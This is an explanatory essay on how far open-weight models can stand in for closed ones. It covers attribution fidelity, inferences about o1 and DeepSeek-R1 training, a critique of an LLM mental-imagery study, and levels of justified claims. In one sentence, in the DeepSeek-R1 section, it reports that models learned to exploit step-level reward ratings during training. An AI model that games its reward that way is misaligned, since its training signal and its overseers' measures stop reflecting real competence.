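| Without "The Danube rises in Germany." | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Without "It flows through more capitals than any other river." | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Without "It passes Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade." | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Both models answer "true" with similar confidence, but model A depends mainly on the general statement and model B on the list of cities. Someone who used A to explain B would credit the wrong sentence for B's answer. The method can also miss evidence. If a third model could use either sentence equally well, removing one would change little, so both would look unimportant.

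Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between two models' log-odds over all questions. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions over all sentences. For both measures, 1 means that one model's values predict the other's perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help predict them at all.

### What eleven models had in common

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on 3,270 BoolQ questions, whose prompts contained 27,516 removable segments. They ran four Qwen models and one Llama model on their own hardware and reached the other six through APIs. Of those six, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed. The other three are larger open-weight Llama models that the researchers treated as closed.

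Across the 30 pairs of one open and one "closed" model, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and median attribution fidelity was 0.404, so an open model's attributions typically accounted for about 40% of the variation in a closed model's. Median attribution fidelity fell to 0.130 when single words were removed instead of sentences.

Random variation in the closed models' responses explains very little of the shortfall. Two runs of GPT-4o gave attributions with a correlation of 0.953, so an ideal surrogate could have reached about that level of fidelity. Some of the agreement is also unrelated to the passage, because removing the question moves most models away from their answers. For passage sentences alone, attribution fidelity was 0.365.

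Models from the same company can also behave differently. On a harder benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84. But when the researchers replaced the system prompt, the changes in the two models' log-odds were only weakly correlated ($r^2 = 0.095$).

### Taking the correct answer into account

The results so far suggest that models' answers match more than the reasons behind them do. The November 2026 revision of the paper qualifies this by noting that much of the prediction fidelity comes from competent models correctly answering "true" or "false".

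Suppose two models have average log-odds of 5 on true items and −5 on false ones, with independent random variation around those averages that has a standard deviation of 2. If half the items are true, the squared correlation is

$$r^2 = \left(\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 2^2}\right)^2 \approx 0.74$$

It is zero among the true items alone and among the false items alone. The models are alike only in how they separate true items from false ones. Attributions are less affected by this problem because each one compares two versions of the same question, so the model's general tendency to favour the right answer cancels out. The table gives the medians for pairs of one open and one closed model.

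| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The gap nearly disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses among those that both models also answer correctly. The reversal is partly due to the selection, because keeping only right answers of one kind removes much of the variation in the log-odds. Chlenski and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic, not as a replacement for the main result.

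Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Ranking all 55 pairs of models by prediction fidelity gave almost the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94). But high prediction fidelity doesn't show that the surrogate relies on the same evidence as the closed model.

### Why similar attention is weak evidence

Attention weights measure how strongly a transformer draws on each token in the prompt, and researchers often treat them as a sign of what a model relied on. Average attention was strongly correlated across the five open models (median $r^2$ = 0.904). But one model's attention had an $r^2$ of only 0.002 with another model's attributions.

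One reason is that attention has no sign, so a sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" can receive equal attention while pushing the answer in opposite directions. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of each sentence's effect, the figure rose to 0.199, which is still low.

The formula for the log-odds suggests another reason. Leaving aside a small correction for rescaling, removing a sentence changes the internal vector by $\Delta h$ and the log-odds by

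$$\Delta\ell = \Delta h \cdot v = \lVert\Delta h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the direction that separates "true" from "false". The open models agreed fairly well on how far a passage sentence moved the internal vector (0.599), but hardly at all on $\cos\theta$ (0.137). Two networks can thus give a sentence the same attention and change by similar amounts, with different consequences for the answer.

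Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because measuring attention requires the weights but gives little evidence about causes, while deleting a sentence needs only an API and measures a causal effect directly. They did not test more precise internal methods, such as copying activity from one run of a network into another, so their results don't show that every internal finding fails to transfer.

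### When the surrogate names the right sentence

Questions varied widely around the average of 0.404. Chlenski and colleagues ranked them by how strongly a single sentence in the passage supported the answer of the open model Qwen2.5-14B. In the top third, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o on 82% of questions, compared with 47% of the remaining questions. A randomly chosen sentence would match GPT-4o's most influential one 29% of the time in the top third, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time.

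The ranking uses only the open model, so a tester can work out in advance where a surrogate is likely to be reliable. Qwen's confidence can't replace the ranking, because it did not improve the match for any of the six closed models. The ranking also works much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones, which often depend on something the passage leaves out and that deleting parts of the passage can't reveal.

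Surrogates are least helpful for explaining mistakes they don't share. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66–80% of the time. A surrogate that fails on the same items is therefore a better choice for explaining why a closed model failed.

Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and GPT-5 because their interfaces did not provide log-probabilities. GPT-4.1's interface returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so the less likely answer was often missing when the model was nearly certain. The study also measures the first token of a direct answer, but most of the models people now want to understand produce reasoning before they answer.

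A tester could estimate a closed model's log-odds by asking each question 100 times and counting the answers. But if the model gives the same answer every time, the tester learns only a lower limit on its confidence. Repeating the BoolQ experiment this way would also take about three million requests per model.

### Guessing how o1 worked

Outsiders also use open models to infer how a company trained a closed one. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is a good test case because people published their guesses before an open model matched its scores. OpenAI (2024) disclosed in the system card that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in a chain of thought, but it did not publish the full training method.

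Many outsiders suspected that o1 used search, writing several candidates for each reasoning step and continuing from those a verifier rated best. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, proposed a version of this that month in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. He pointed to o1's high price per token, a graph in which accuracy rose with the computation spent on answering, and published reasoning in which the model went back and checked its work.

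According to a summary by Blaho (2024), OpenAI's o1 team had already told users on 13 September that o1 was a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, not a "system". Lambert knew of such a statement but thought it might be incomplete, since a single model could both write the reasoning steps and rate them.

Attempts to copy o1 also explored search. In October 2024, *O1 Replication Journey* described building reward models (networks trained to score outputs) and trees of alternative reasoning steps. That December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* listed search as one of four key components. In a lecture from late 2024, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter left four possibilities open: guessing and checking, rewards for individual steps, search, and learning to correct mistakes.

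Lambert changed position that December in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, arguing that reinforcement learning with a single chain of thought could explain everything. OpenAI could have produced even the graph without search, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. The evidence that had suggested search was therefore consistent with both explanations.

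### What DeepSeek-R1 added

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an initial version, R1-Zero, the researchers had a base model write 16 answers to each question. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, and training then made the better answers more likely. The strength of the push for answer $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

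$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, without anyone having to judge the steps in between.

DeepSeek's researchers tried rating individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the ratings. They added that their failure did not prove the approach could never work. The journal version of their work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), contrasts R1 with tree search because R1 spends more tokens on harder problems without a separate search procedure.

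R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The final R1, whose training had more stages, scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for o1. So a company can match o1 on this test without search or step-by-step verifiers, and o1's score is no longer a reason to think OpenAI used them.

R1 shows that one recipe is sufficient, but not that OpenAI used it, because other recipes can produce similar scores. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reports surpassing o1-preview, an early version of o1, by simple distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 72.6% on the same competition, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

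Statements by OpenAI's staff are more direct evidence, because they concern o1 itself. They make it unlikely that o1 runs a separate search program when answering, but they don't rule out the use of search in training. OpenAI could have used search to find good solutions and then trained o1 to write similar reasoning in one continuous chain.

R1 may not be a fully independent replication either. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, though he gave no details. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that, according to DeepSeek's researchers, the base model's training data may unintentionally have included outputs from OpenAI's models.

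DeepSeek checked whether its method needed exposure to o1's outputs by training Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 competition, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the method can improve reasoning without any examples from o1. But 22.3% is far below o1's score, so we can't tell from this check how much R1's performance depended on its base model's training data.

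### Conditions for transferring an explanation

A stand-in should succeed and fail on the same items as the closed model when given the same prompts and tools. If it can't do the task, it has no mechanism for doing it that we could study. Open-weight models score low on the mental imagery task in the next section, so they are poor stand-ins for that task.

The open-weight model and the closed model should also respond alike to the same changes in the input, and those changes should test the claim being made. Deleting sentences from a problem can support a claim about which evidence a model uses. To support a claim about the procedure a model follows, researchers need to alter the problem's rules or make the problem larger. A claim about a circuit requires internal evidence, which outsiders can collect only from the open-weight model.

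One open model is rarely enough as a stand-in, because open models differ from one another. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated a study that had used a single closed model that has since been withdrawn. The models read stories in which someone moves an object, with or without another character seeing it, and had to complete a sentence about where that character thinks the object is. Only 14 of the 41 open-weight models were reliably sensitive to what the character knew, so a researcher who picked one at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding the effect. A mechanism that appears in several families of models, and in both larger and smaller ones, is more likely to carry over to the closed model.

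Finally, the mechanism should predict something new about the closed model, and a tester should check that prediction. This would help in a case from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). When a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may wrongly give Los Angeles as the real location, or give the real location when asked what James believes. *Mechanist* reports such failures in GPT, Gemini and Claude, but traces the mechanism only in Pythia and OLMo, because the analysis required copies of the weights from throughout training.

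In a small Pythia model, switching off one attention head, a unit of the attention mechanism, cut accuracy about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34 but left accuracy about the fact at 0.71. Switching off a few other heads cut accuracy about the fact from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy about the belief to 1.00. If Claude also has separate components for the two questions, some changes to the prompt should lower its accuracy on one but not the other. Finding such changes would support applying the Pythia result to Claude, but it would not show that Claude has corresponding heads, and a single process might respond to the changes in the same way.

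*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) states clearly which evidence came from which models. In 145 runs, three closed models, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1, described their own processing at length, and the word "glint" appeared rarely but consistently. Dadfar chose to study it because of the closed models' behaviour, but writes that the procedure for finding the related internal activity "uses only Llama 3.1 activations".

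Llama's use of another word, "loop", correlated with greater similarity between successive activations ($r = 0.44$ over 50 runs). In Qwen 2.5, different words, such as "mirror", correlated with a different measure of internal activity. Since the two open models differ, their results cannot show what, if anything, "glint" corresponds to inside Claude.

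## A worked example: a mental imagery task on which some models outscore people

Mental imagery is experience that resembles perception but occurs without the thing perceived, as when someone pictures a friend's face with their eyes shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* says it was traditionally thought to be caused by picture-like representations in the mind or brain, but not everyone accepts this now. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models a classic imagery task, and the best models outscored people. They suggest that language alone may be enough to solve the task. Every model that beat people was closed, so the evidence for that explanation comes from the models' behaviour.

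### From a D and a J to an umbrella

In one item, the solver has to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella.

A solver can reach the answer without picturing anything. The D's straight side can run from (0, 0) to (0, 2), with its curve reaching furthest right at (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves every point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so the straight side then runs from (0, 0) to (−2, 0) and the curve peaks at (−1, 1), making a dome with a flat edge underneath. The J hangs from the middle of the flat edge, at (−1, 0), and ends in a hook, so the two letters together form an umbrella.

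A model could answer "umbrella" by writing these steps in its reasoning tokens, guessing from the names of the parts, having a tool draw the figure, or forming something like a picture inside the network. It could also recall the item from its training data, since the item has been in print since 1989. The answer alone does not show which of these the model did.

The item comes from *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989). Other psychologists had argued that nobody could discover a new object in a mental image, because the image contains only the interpretation under which the person formed it. To test this, the researchers asked twelve students to guess after each step what the figure would become, and to draw it at the end. Nobody guessed right after the first step, and only 3 of 72 guesses were right after the second. Of the 11 students whose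 drawings showed the D and J combined correctly, 10 had already named the umbrella. Other items were much harder. Of the eight students who built the pine tree correctly, only one recognised it.

The drawings and the early guesses were controls, and they showed that students usually had to build the whole figure correctly before they could name the object. McCarty and Morales did not reuse either control, so they know less about how their solvers reached an answer.

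Finke and colleagues concluded that mental images contain information about a shape's geometry. McCarty and Morales describe the task as one that is supposed to be solvable only with pictures, which is a stronger claim. The coordinates above also contain the geometry without being a picture. Slezak questioned the method of the 1989 experiments and tested the pictorial theory again in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*

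### Sixty items and 1,911 different answers

McCarty and Morales used the 12 items from two of the 1989 experiments and wrote 48 new ones. One hundred people each tried about 15 randomly selected items, while the models tried all 60.

More than one answer can be reasonable, so there was no fixed answer key. Another 376 people rated the 1,911 different answers from 1 (no fit) to 5 (a complete fit), and each answer received about five ratings. These raters gave high marks to over-literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. To correct for this, McCarty and Morales rated every answer themselves and averaged their mean rating with the crowd's.

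The table shows the models that scored higher than people. The last column is a rough 95% margin for each lead, explained below.

| Solver | Mean rating | Lead over people | Reported p-value | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.85 | | | |
| o3 | 3.13 | 0.28 | .0067 | ±0.37 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | 0.46 | below .0001 | ±0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | 0.50 | .0004 | ±0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | 0.80 | below .0001 | ±0.34 |

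When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. McCarty and Morales made 18, so they divided the usual threshold of .05 by 18 and required a p-value below .0028. The p-value for o3 is .0067, which is above that threshold, but the paper lists o3 among the models that significantly surpass people.

The claim may be left over from the paper's first version, whose statistical test treated every rating point as a separate success or failure. This meant that o3's 180 answers counted as 900 trials, and its lead had a p-value below .00001. The later version compares whole answers, which is clearly better, but the wording about o3 did not change.

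Even the newer test probably overstates the evidence a little, because the 180 answers come from three runs through the same 60 items, and a model that misreads an item once will often misread it again. The margins in the table are therefore based on 60 answers per model, as if repeat runs added no new information. With those margins, o3's lead could easily be zero, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still have clear leads. Comparing results item by item would be better still, because the items vary so much in difficulty.

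### Three explanations, and why behaviour struggles to separate them

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. The first is purely propositional imagery, in which a model reasons from descriptions and has learned everything it knows about shapes from text. In the second, the model still reasons from descriptions, but training on images has given it visual knowledge that text may lack, such as how thick an umbrella's handle usually looks. The third is pictorial imagery, in which the model builds and transforms something like an internal picture. They think the third is less likely, because models that generate images often fail to combine parts correctly. They also discuss the possibility of a system that represents where things are but not what they look like.

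In its strict form, the first explanation applies only to models that were not trained on images. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all accept images as input, so it cannot apply to them. They might still solve these items without using anything they learned from images, but that is harder to test.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, defined a proposition as an abstract unit that can be true or false and follows rules of formation. A proposition need not be in words, since a computer's database can express one as well as a sentence can. Anderson used "picture" for a spatially structured array of points. A neural network's internal activity is a list of numbers, which might work like propositions, like a picture, or like neither.

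Anderson argued that behaviour alone cannot show which format a mind uses, because a theory has to specify both a representation and the processes that act on it. Roughly, suppose that $g$ translates every picture into a description and $g^{-1}$ translates it back without loss. If a process $P$ turns one picture into the next, a system that stores only descriptions can use

$$P' = g \circ P \circ g^{-1}$$

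and will give the same answers. Rotating a picture of a D and replacing each $(x, y)$ with $(-y, x)$ are a simple case of this.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusion, partly because it assumes this kind of reversible translation. That assumption fails for a phrase such as "a dome with a hooked stick", from which nobody can recover the exact figure. A system that stored only such phrases would make mistakes that a system with a full picture would not, so behaviour can rule out some crude descriptive formats. It is much less likely to distinguish a picture from a complete list of coordinates. Anderson thought that efficiency and simplicity might narrow the choice, and that decisive physiological data could settle it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to physiological data is its internal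 activity.

### New items

The results on the 48 new items are good evidence against recall of exact answers. If the models had simply remembered the old items, their scores should have dropped much more than people's on the new ones. In the paper's first version, which gives scores as percentages of the maximum, GPT-5 scored 76.6% on the old items and 64.6% on the new ones, while people scored 63.0% and 52.6%. GPT-5's drop of 12.0 points was only slightly larger than people's drop of 10.4, so it shows little sign of having remembered the old items. The score for o3 rose from 61.1% to 64.9%.

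The argument is weaker for Gemini 3 Pro. The first version had no results for that model, but it already linked to a public repository containing the new items and their intended answers. The items and answers could have entered Gemini's training data if Google collected that data after the repository became public.

A model could still get new items right by educated guessing. Plenty of text describes what letters look like, and the answers are familiar objects, so a model might connect "dome" and "hook" with an umbrella without working out where the parts go. The 1989 guessing control would help detect this. Testers could give a model only the first two steps, or all the steps without the direction of the rotation, and see how often it still names the object. The result on new items doesn't favor or rule out any of the three formats, since a model could build an unfamiliar figure in any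 of them.

### Reasoning effort

GPT-5's mean rating fell with its reasoning effort, from 3.35 at high effort to 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal. The lowest possible rating is 1, so between high and minimal effort GPT-5 lost more than half of its points above 1.

GPT-5's score fell clearly at low and minimal reasoning effort, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between high and medium effort was not significant. This weakens the idea that GPT-5 recognised most answers at once, from memory or by association, because recognition should not need long reasoning.

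McCarty and Morales read the result as a sign that language helps to solve the task. That is plausible, but the extra tokens could also have helped by allowing more computation or repeated guesses. The effort result also does not rule out any of the three formats. A system with a hidden drawing tool might use it more often at high effort, and a model with a picture-like internal state could use its reasoning text to update that state step by step, as a person might talk themselves through a rotation.

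### Making o3 draw the steps

McCarty and Morales also had o3 use GPT-image-1, OpenAI's image generator, to draw each step. Each time, the generator received the previous picture and an instruction to change it. One item starts with two capital Bs side by side. The left one is mirrored, the two upright lines slide together, and a small v goes on top to make a butterfly.

With the pictures, o3's mean fell from 3.13 to 2.77. McCarty and Morales call this a significant decrease, but its p-value of .0087 is above both corrected thresholds they use elsewhere (.0028 for comparisons with people and .0071 for reasoning effort). Adding pictures made no significant difference for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

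If the drop is real, it is weak evidence against the suspicion that o3 was already secretly using the same generator, because adding it openly should then have changed little. The drop is almost no evidence about internal pictures, because GPT-image-1 is a separate program that often misplaces parts. A bad drawing of a butterfly could also mislead a person who can imagine one well.

A simple control would separate the effect of using pictures from the effect of their quality. A short program could draw every step correctly, and o3 could receive those drawings instead of the generator's. If its score rose well above 3.13, the generator's mistakes probably caused the drop. If the score stayed low, o3 may be poor at using pictures for this task, or the extra images may distract it.

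### Qwen and the other open models

Qwen 3 is an open-weight text model, and Qwen 3 VL is a related model that also trained on images. Comparing them comes closest to testing whether knowledge from images helps. Qwen 3 averaged 1.58 and Qwen 3 VL averaged 1.99, but the difference was not significant.

Image training may still have made a difference. The gap of 0.41 points is larger than o3's lead over people. If each model gave 60 answers, the 95% margin would be about ±0.38, so the data are consistent with a benefit anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.8 points. Both models also scored close to the floor, which left little success for image training to improve. The result slightly weakens the claim that image training is enough for good performance, but it doesn't show whether image training helped the models that did well.

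None of the open-weight models, which also included DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss, reached the human mean. This counts somewhat against the argument that language alone is sufficient. The strongest support for that argument would be a model that does well without image training, and the study has no such model. All the models that beat the human mean had trained on images, which fits the second explanation better than the first. But they probably differ from Qwen in size and in many other parts of their training, any of which could explain the gap in scores.

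The open models also performed too poorly to stand in for the closed ones, so the most direct test, examining a model's internal representations, was not possible. McCarty and Morales propose doing this once an open model performs well enough.

### Could something have been drawing in the background?

McCarty and Morales infer that the models generated no images unless asked to, because ordinary requests cost less than requests that produce images. This is reasonable evidence against a separately billed image generator, but it does not rule out cheaper ways of drawing, such as plotting a D and a J with a few lines of code, which costs almost nothing.

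A model can draw with text characters, and the result is a picture in Anderson's sense. A 20-by-20 grid would take about 400 tokens at one token per character, which would be easy to miss in the bill for a long stretch of hidden reasoning. If GPT-5 drew figures this way, "language alone" would be true of its output but would misdescribe its method. Cost can't reveal a picture-like state inside the network, because that state would be part of the ordinary calculation.

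The default settings are somewhat better evidence. McCarty and Morales sent their requests through the companies' APIs, where tools are normally off by default, so an image generator probably wasn't running.

Defaults cause a different problem in comparisons between models. The OpenAI reasoning models in the main comparison ran at high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its own amount of reasoning, and the Claude models had fixed token budgets. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran at a temperature of 0.1, while the OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning models had to run at 1.0. McCarty and Morales suspect that the low temperature may have hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro. Score differences between the companies' models could therefore come partly from settings. But a poor setting would lower a model's score, so it would not explain why a model beat people.

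### Did people and models do the same task?

People heard the items and had to work from memory, without drawing. The models received the items as text, which they could reread at any step, and they could write intermediate text before answering. The restrictions on people make sense in a study of human imagery, where drawing would defeat the purpose, but they make the comparison of ability uneven.

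This could matter because GPT-5's mean score was close to people's at medium effort and below theirs at low or minimal effort. Nobody knows how much written notes would raise people's scores, but several items have four or more parts to keep track of, so the gain could be large.

People also gave some form of "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never did. If those responses received the minimum rating of 1, leaving them out would raise the human mean from 2.85 to about 2.92. That would remove a quarter of o3's lead but only a small part of Gemini 3 Pro's.

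The ratings are harder to assess. McCarty and Morales wrote the new items, knew the intended answers and supplied half of every score. They gave more top ratings than the crowd did, which they attribute partly to knowing what each item was meant to show. This would favour the models if models give the intended answer more often than people, who may prefer another reasonable answer. If the crowd's ratings showed no difference between o3 and people, McCarty and Morales's ratings would have to favour o3 by 0.56 points to produce its overall lead. They would have to favour Gemini 3 Pro by 1.60 points, which is far less likely. The separate ratings are public, so anyone can recalculate the means from the crowd's ratings alone.

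### How people and models went wrong

*Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, a conference abstract by McCarty and Morales (2026), reports that people and models made radically different mistakes on many items. Answers varied less between models than between people. Both people and models sometimes got a step or the proportions wrong, so that a balloon with a string and a bow became a stick person.

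These errors make it less likely that the models solve the items just as people do. According to the abstract, similar scores may hide important computational differences. But the errors do not show what format the models' representations take. Listening and reading tend to produce different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text could agree with one another whatever representation they use.

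McCarty and Morales also draw on aphantasia, the inability to form voluntary mental images. One participant had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about vividness of imagery, yet came fifth out of 100 on the task. If that person really used no visual representations, the task can be solved without them. However, *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia* notes that people with aphantasia can reactivate the visual cortex during imagery tasks, so they may be using visual representations that they do not experience as images. One participant could not settle this, and showing that a person can solve the task without visual representations would not show that GPT-5 does.

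### What the study supports

GPT-5 at high effort and Gemini 3 Pro got better average ratings for their answers than people who listened and could not draw. The evidence for o3 is too weak to say the same. Exact recall probably doesn't explain GPT-5's score, and some kind of extended computation contributed to it.

The study gives no strong reason to prefer descriptions drawn purely from text over descriptions informed by images, and it cannot rule out internal pictures. "Emergent mental imagery" is a fair name if it means only the ability to do the task. McCarty and Morales are cautious about this in places. In the first version of their paper, they say they cannot speculate about the underlying causes because the best models have closed weights and architectures.

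### A follow-up that could separate the explanations

A better test would centre on an open-weight model running on the researchers' own computers, without an image generator, code tool or web access. The researchers would then know that the model had no such tools, and they could read all of its reasoning text, including any grids it drew. Closed models could take the same items, but the researchers should report those results separately.

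The items should use invented shapes defined in words. For example, a "zib" is an upright line with a half-circle on its right that joins the line's two ends, and a "tof" is an upright line whose lower end curves to the left. These are the letters D and J under new names. A matched version would use the letters' real names but include the same definitions to keep the lengths equal. A model that builds the figure should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on what people have written about letters should do worse with zibs and tofs.

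Fixed questions could replace most of the ratings. For example, a question could ask whether a tof touches a straight or a curved edge when it hangs from the bottom centre of a zib that has turned left. The answer is straight, but it would be curved if the zib had turned right, so a solver that ignores the direction will get only half of the questions in such pairs right. A short program can generate the items and calculate the answers. A separate question would ask what object the figure resembles, because building a figure and recognising it may depend on different knowledge.

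People would read the items on a screen, as the models do, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to work without notes, with written notes or with drawings. The model would answer with and without reasoning tokens. The closest comparison is between a model that can reason in text and people allowed to write but not draw. The scores of people allowed to draw would show how much drawing helps.

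Finally, the researchers would continue training two copies of an open-weights model, one on text alone and the other on the same text plus images. The original model must be text-only. Both copies need to score well above the floor, so the researchers may have to begin with one-step items and add steps gradually. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct, they would need about 350 items for each copy, or fewer if they compare the copies item by item.

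| Explanation | Text-only copy | Copy trained on images as well |
|---|---|---|
| Purely propositional | Builds figures and names objects well | Little or no better |
| Propositional, with knowledge from images | Builds figures well but is worse at naming objects | Better mainly at naming |
| Pictorial, learned from images | Poor at both | Better at both |

These predictions are less tidy than the table suggests, because text alone might teach a network to form a map-like layout, and image training might improve its reasoning about descriptions. The researchers would therefore also need to examine the network's internal activity. They could find the activity that encodes the tof's position, change it so that the tof sits above the zib, and ask several questions about the figure. If the network stores positions, all the answers that depend on the tof's place should change together, whereas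 if it stores a separate statement for each relation, only some should change. Finding that they all change together would rule out a simple list of relations, but it would fit both an internal picture and a list of coordinates. Telling those two apart would take a closer study of how the network carries out the rotation.

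## Stating a justified claim and asking developers for missing facts

A news story about the imagery study might say, "GPT-5 pictures objects in its mind better than people do." That sentence makes claims about a score, a general ability, and what happens inside the network, and each claim needs different evidence.

### Five levels of claim

The table runs from the easiest kind of claim to justify to the hardest, and rewrites the sentence for each level.

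| Claim | Evidence needed | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This system scored X on this date | The settings, items, grading and margin of error | "In 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort averaged 3.35 out of 5 on 60 imagery items. People who listened and could not draw averaged 2.85." |
| 2. A named factor does not explain the score | A control for which that factor predicts a different result | "Memory of the items published in 1989 probably does not explain GPT-5's lead, which was 13.6 percentage points on those items and 12.0 on new ones." |
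| 3. The performance extends over a stated range of variants | Many items drawn from that range | "GPT-5 also outscored people on 48 new items of the same kind." |
| 4. The system behaves as if it follows procedure A | Right answers and errors that A predicts and its rivals do not | "GPT-5 answers as if it works out where each part of the figure goes." |
| 5. The system implements A internally | Internal activity that encodes A's steps, and answers that change as predicted when researchers alter it | "GPT-5 stores the positions of the parts and uses them to name the object." |

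McCarty and Morales's data support the first three sentences. The last two would need new experiments, and the fifth would also need GPT-5's weights.

A change in wording can raise a claim above level 1. Under Michaelov and colleagues' checklist for authors and reviewers, a report that a system did something once needs no evidence that the system is stable. Predicting that it will do so again, or crediting it with a capacity, counts as a generalisation. "GPT-5 scored 3.35" is therefore a level 1 claim, but "GPT-5 can solve imagery tasks" is a level 3 claim.

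A level 2 claim should include the largest effect that the control could have missed. In the earlier example of a 12-point drop on new items, the comparison with a reference model could not rule out that leaked answers had added up to 14 points. "We found no contamination" would be true, but it would mislead most readers.

For level 3, the tester should describe the range precisely enough for someone else to write new items from it. Even a perfect score leaves some room for failure. If a system passes all $n$ items in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

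$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that passes 60 items out of 60 could still fail on up to about 5% of the range. This limit does not apply outside the range, such as to figures made from invented shapes.

A level 4 claim should list the rival explanations that the tests ruled out, because "as if" covers every procedure that would have given the same results. For example, the clock and pizza networks would both justify the same level 4 sentence about modular addition.

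Claims at level 5 need a stated range too. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, but that alone does not show that the model uses the same paths to add ten-digit numbers.

### Should researchers use closed models at all?

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, partly because they see no reliable way around the credit assignment problem. They think reviewers may reject a paper for drawing conclusions from a closed model without justifying the choice and limiting its claims.

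They make exceptions for work that does not depend on how the system succeeded, such as showing that some system can do a task. Likewise, a mathematician can check a proof regardless of what produced it. Closed products also suit research on how people use AI, since most people use them.

Their position on credit assignment seems too strict for level 2 claims. A tester can rule out a factor without a full list of the system's components. Carlini's chess tests made a hidden engine very unlikely, even though he had no inside information from OpenAI. Michaelov and colleagues partly allow for this kind of argument in their checklist. They accept that text output may be enough for a claim about a capability if the analysis is very careful and has a strong theoretical basis, though they expect most such claims to need the model's probabilities as well.

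However, ruling out one factor does not show which of the others explains the result. Carlini's tests did not show how the model chose its moves, and they applied only to the version he tested. Outsiders can therefore justify some level 2 and level 3 claims about a whole closed system, but they often cannot tell how much the language model itself contributes.

Another argument for studying closed models is that the strongest abilities may appear nowhere else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks, were closed and the next four were open-weight. Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI both estimate that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by about four months on average.

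Michaelov and colleagues reply that a closed model's lead is a claim that needs evidence. They would not accept it unless someone has dealt with the problems of versions and hidden components. They also think reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model.

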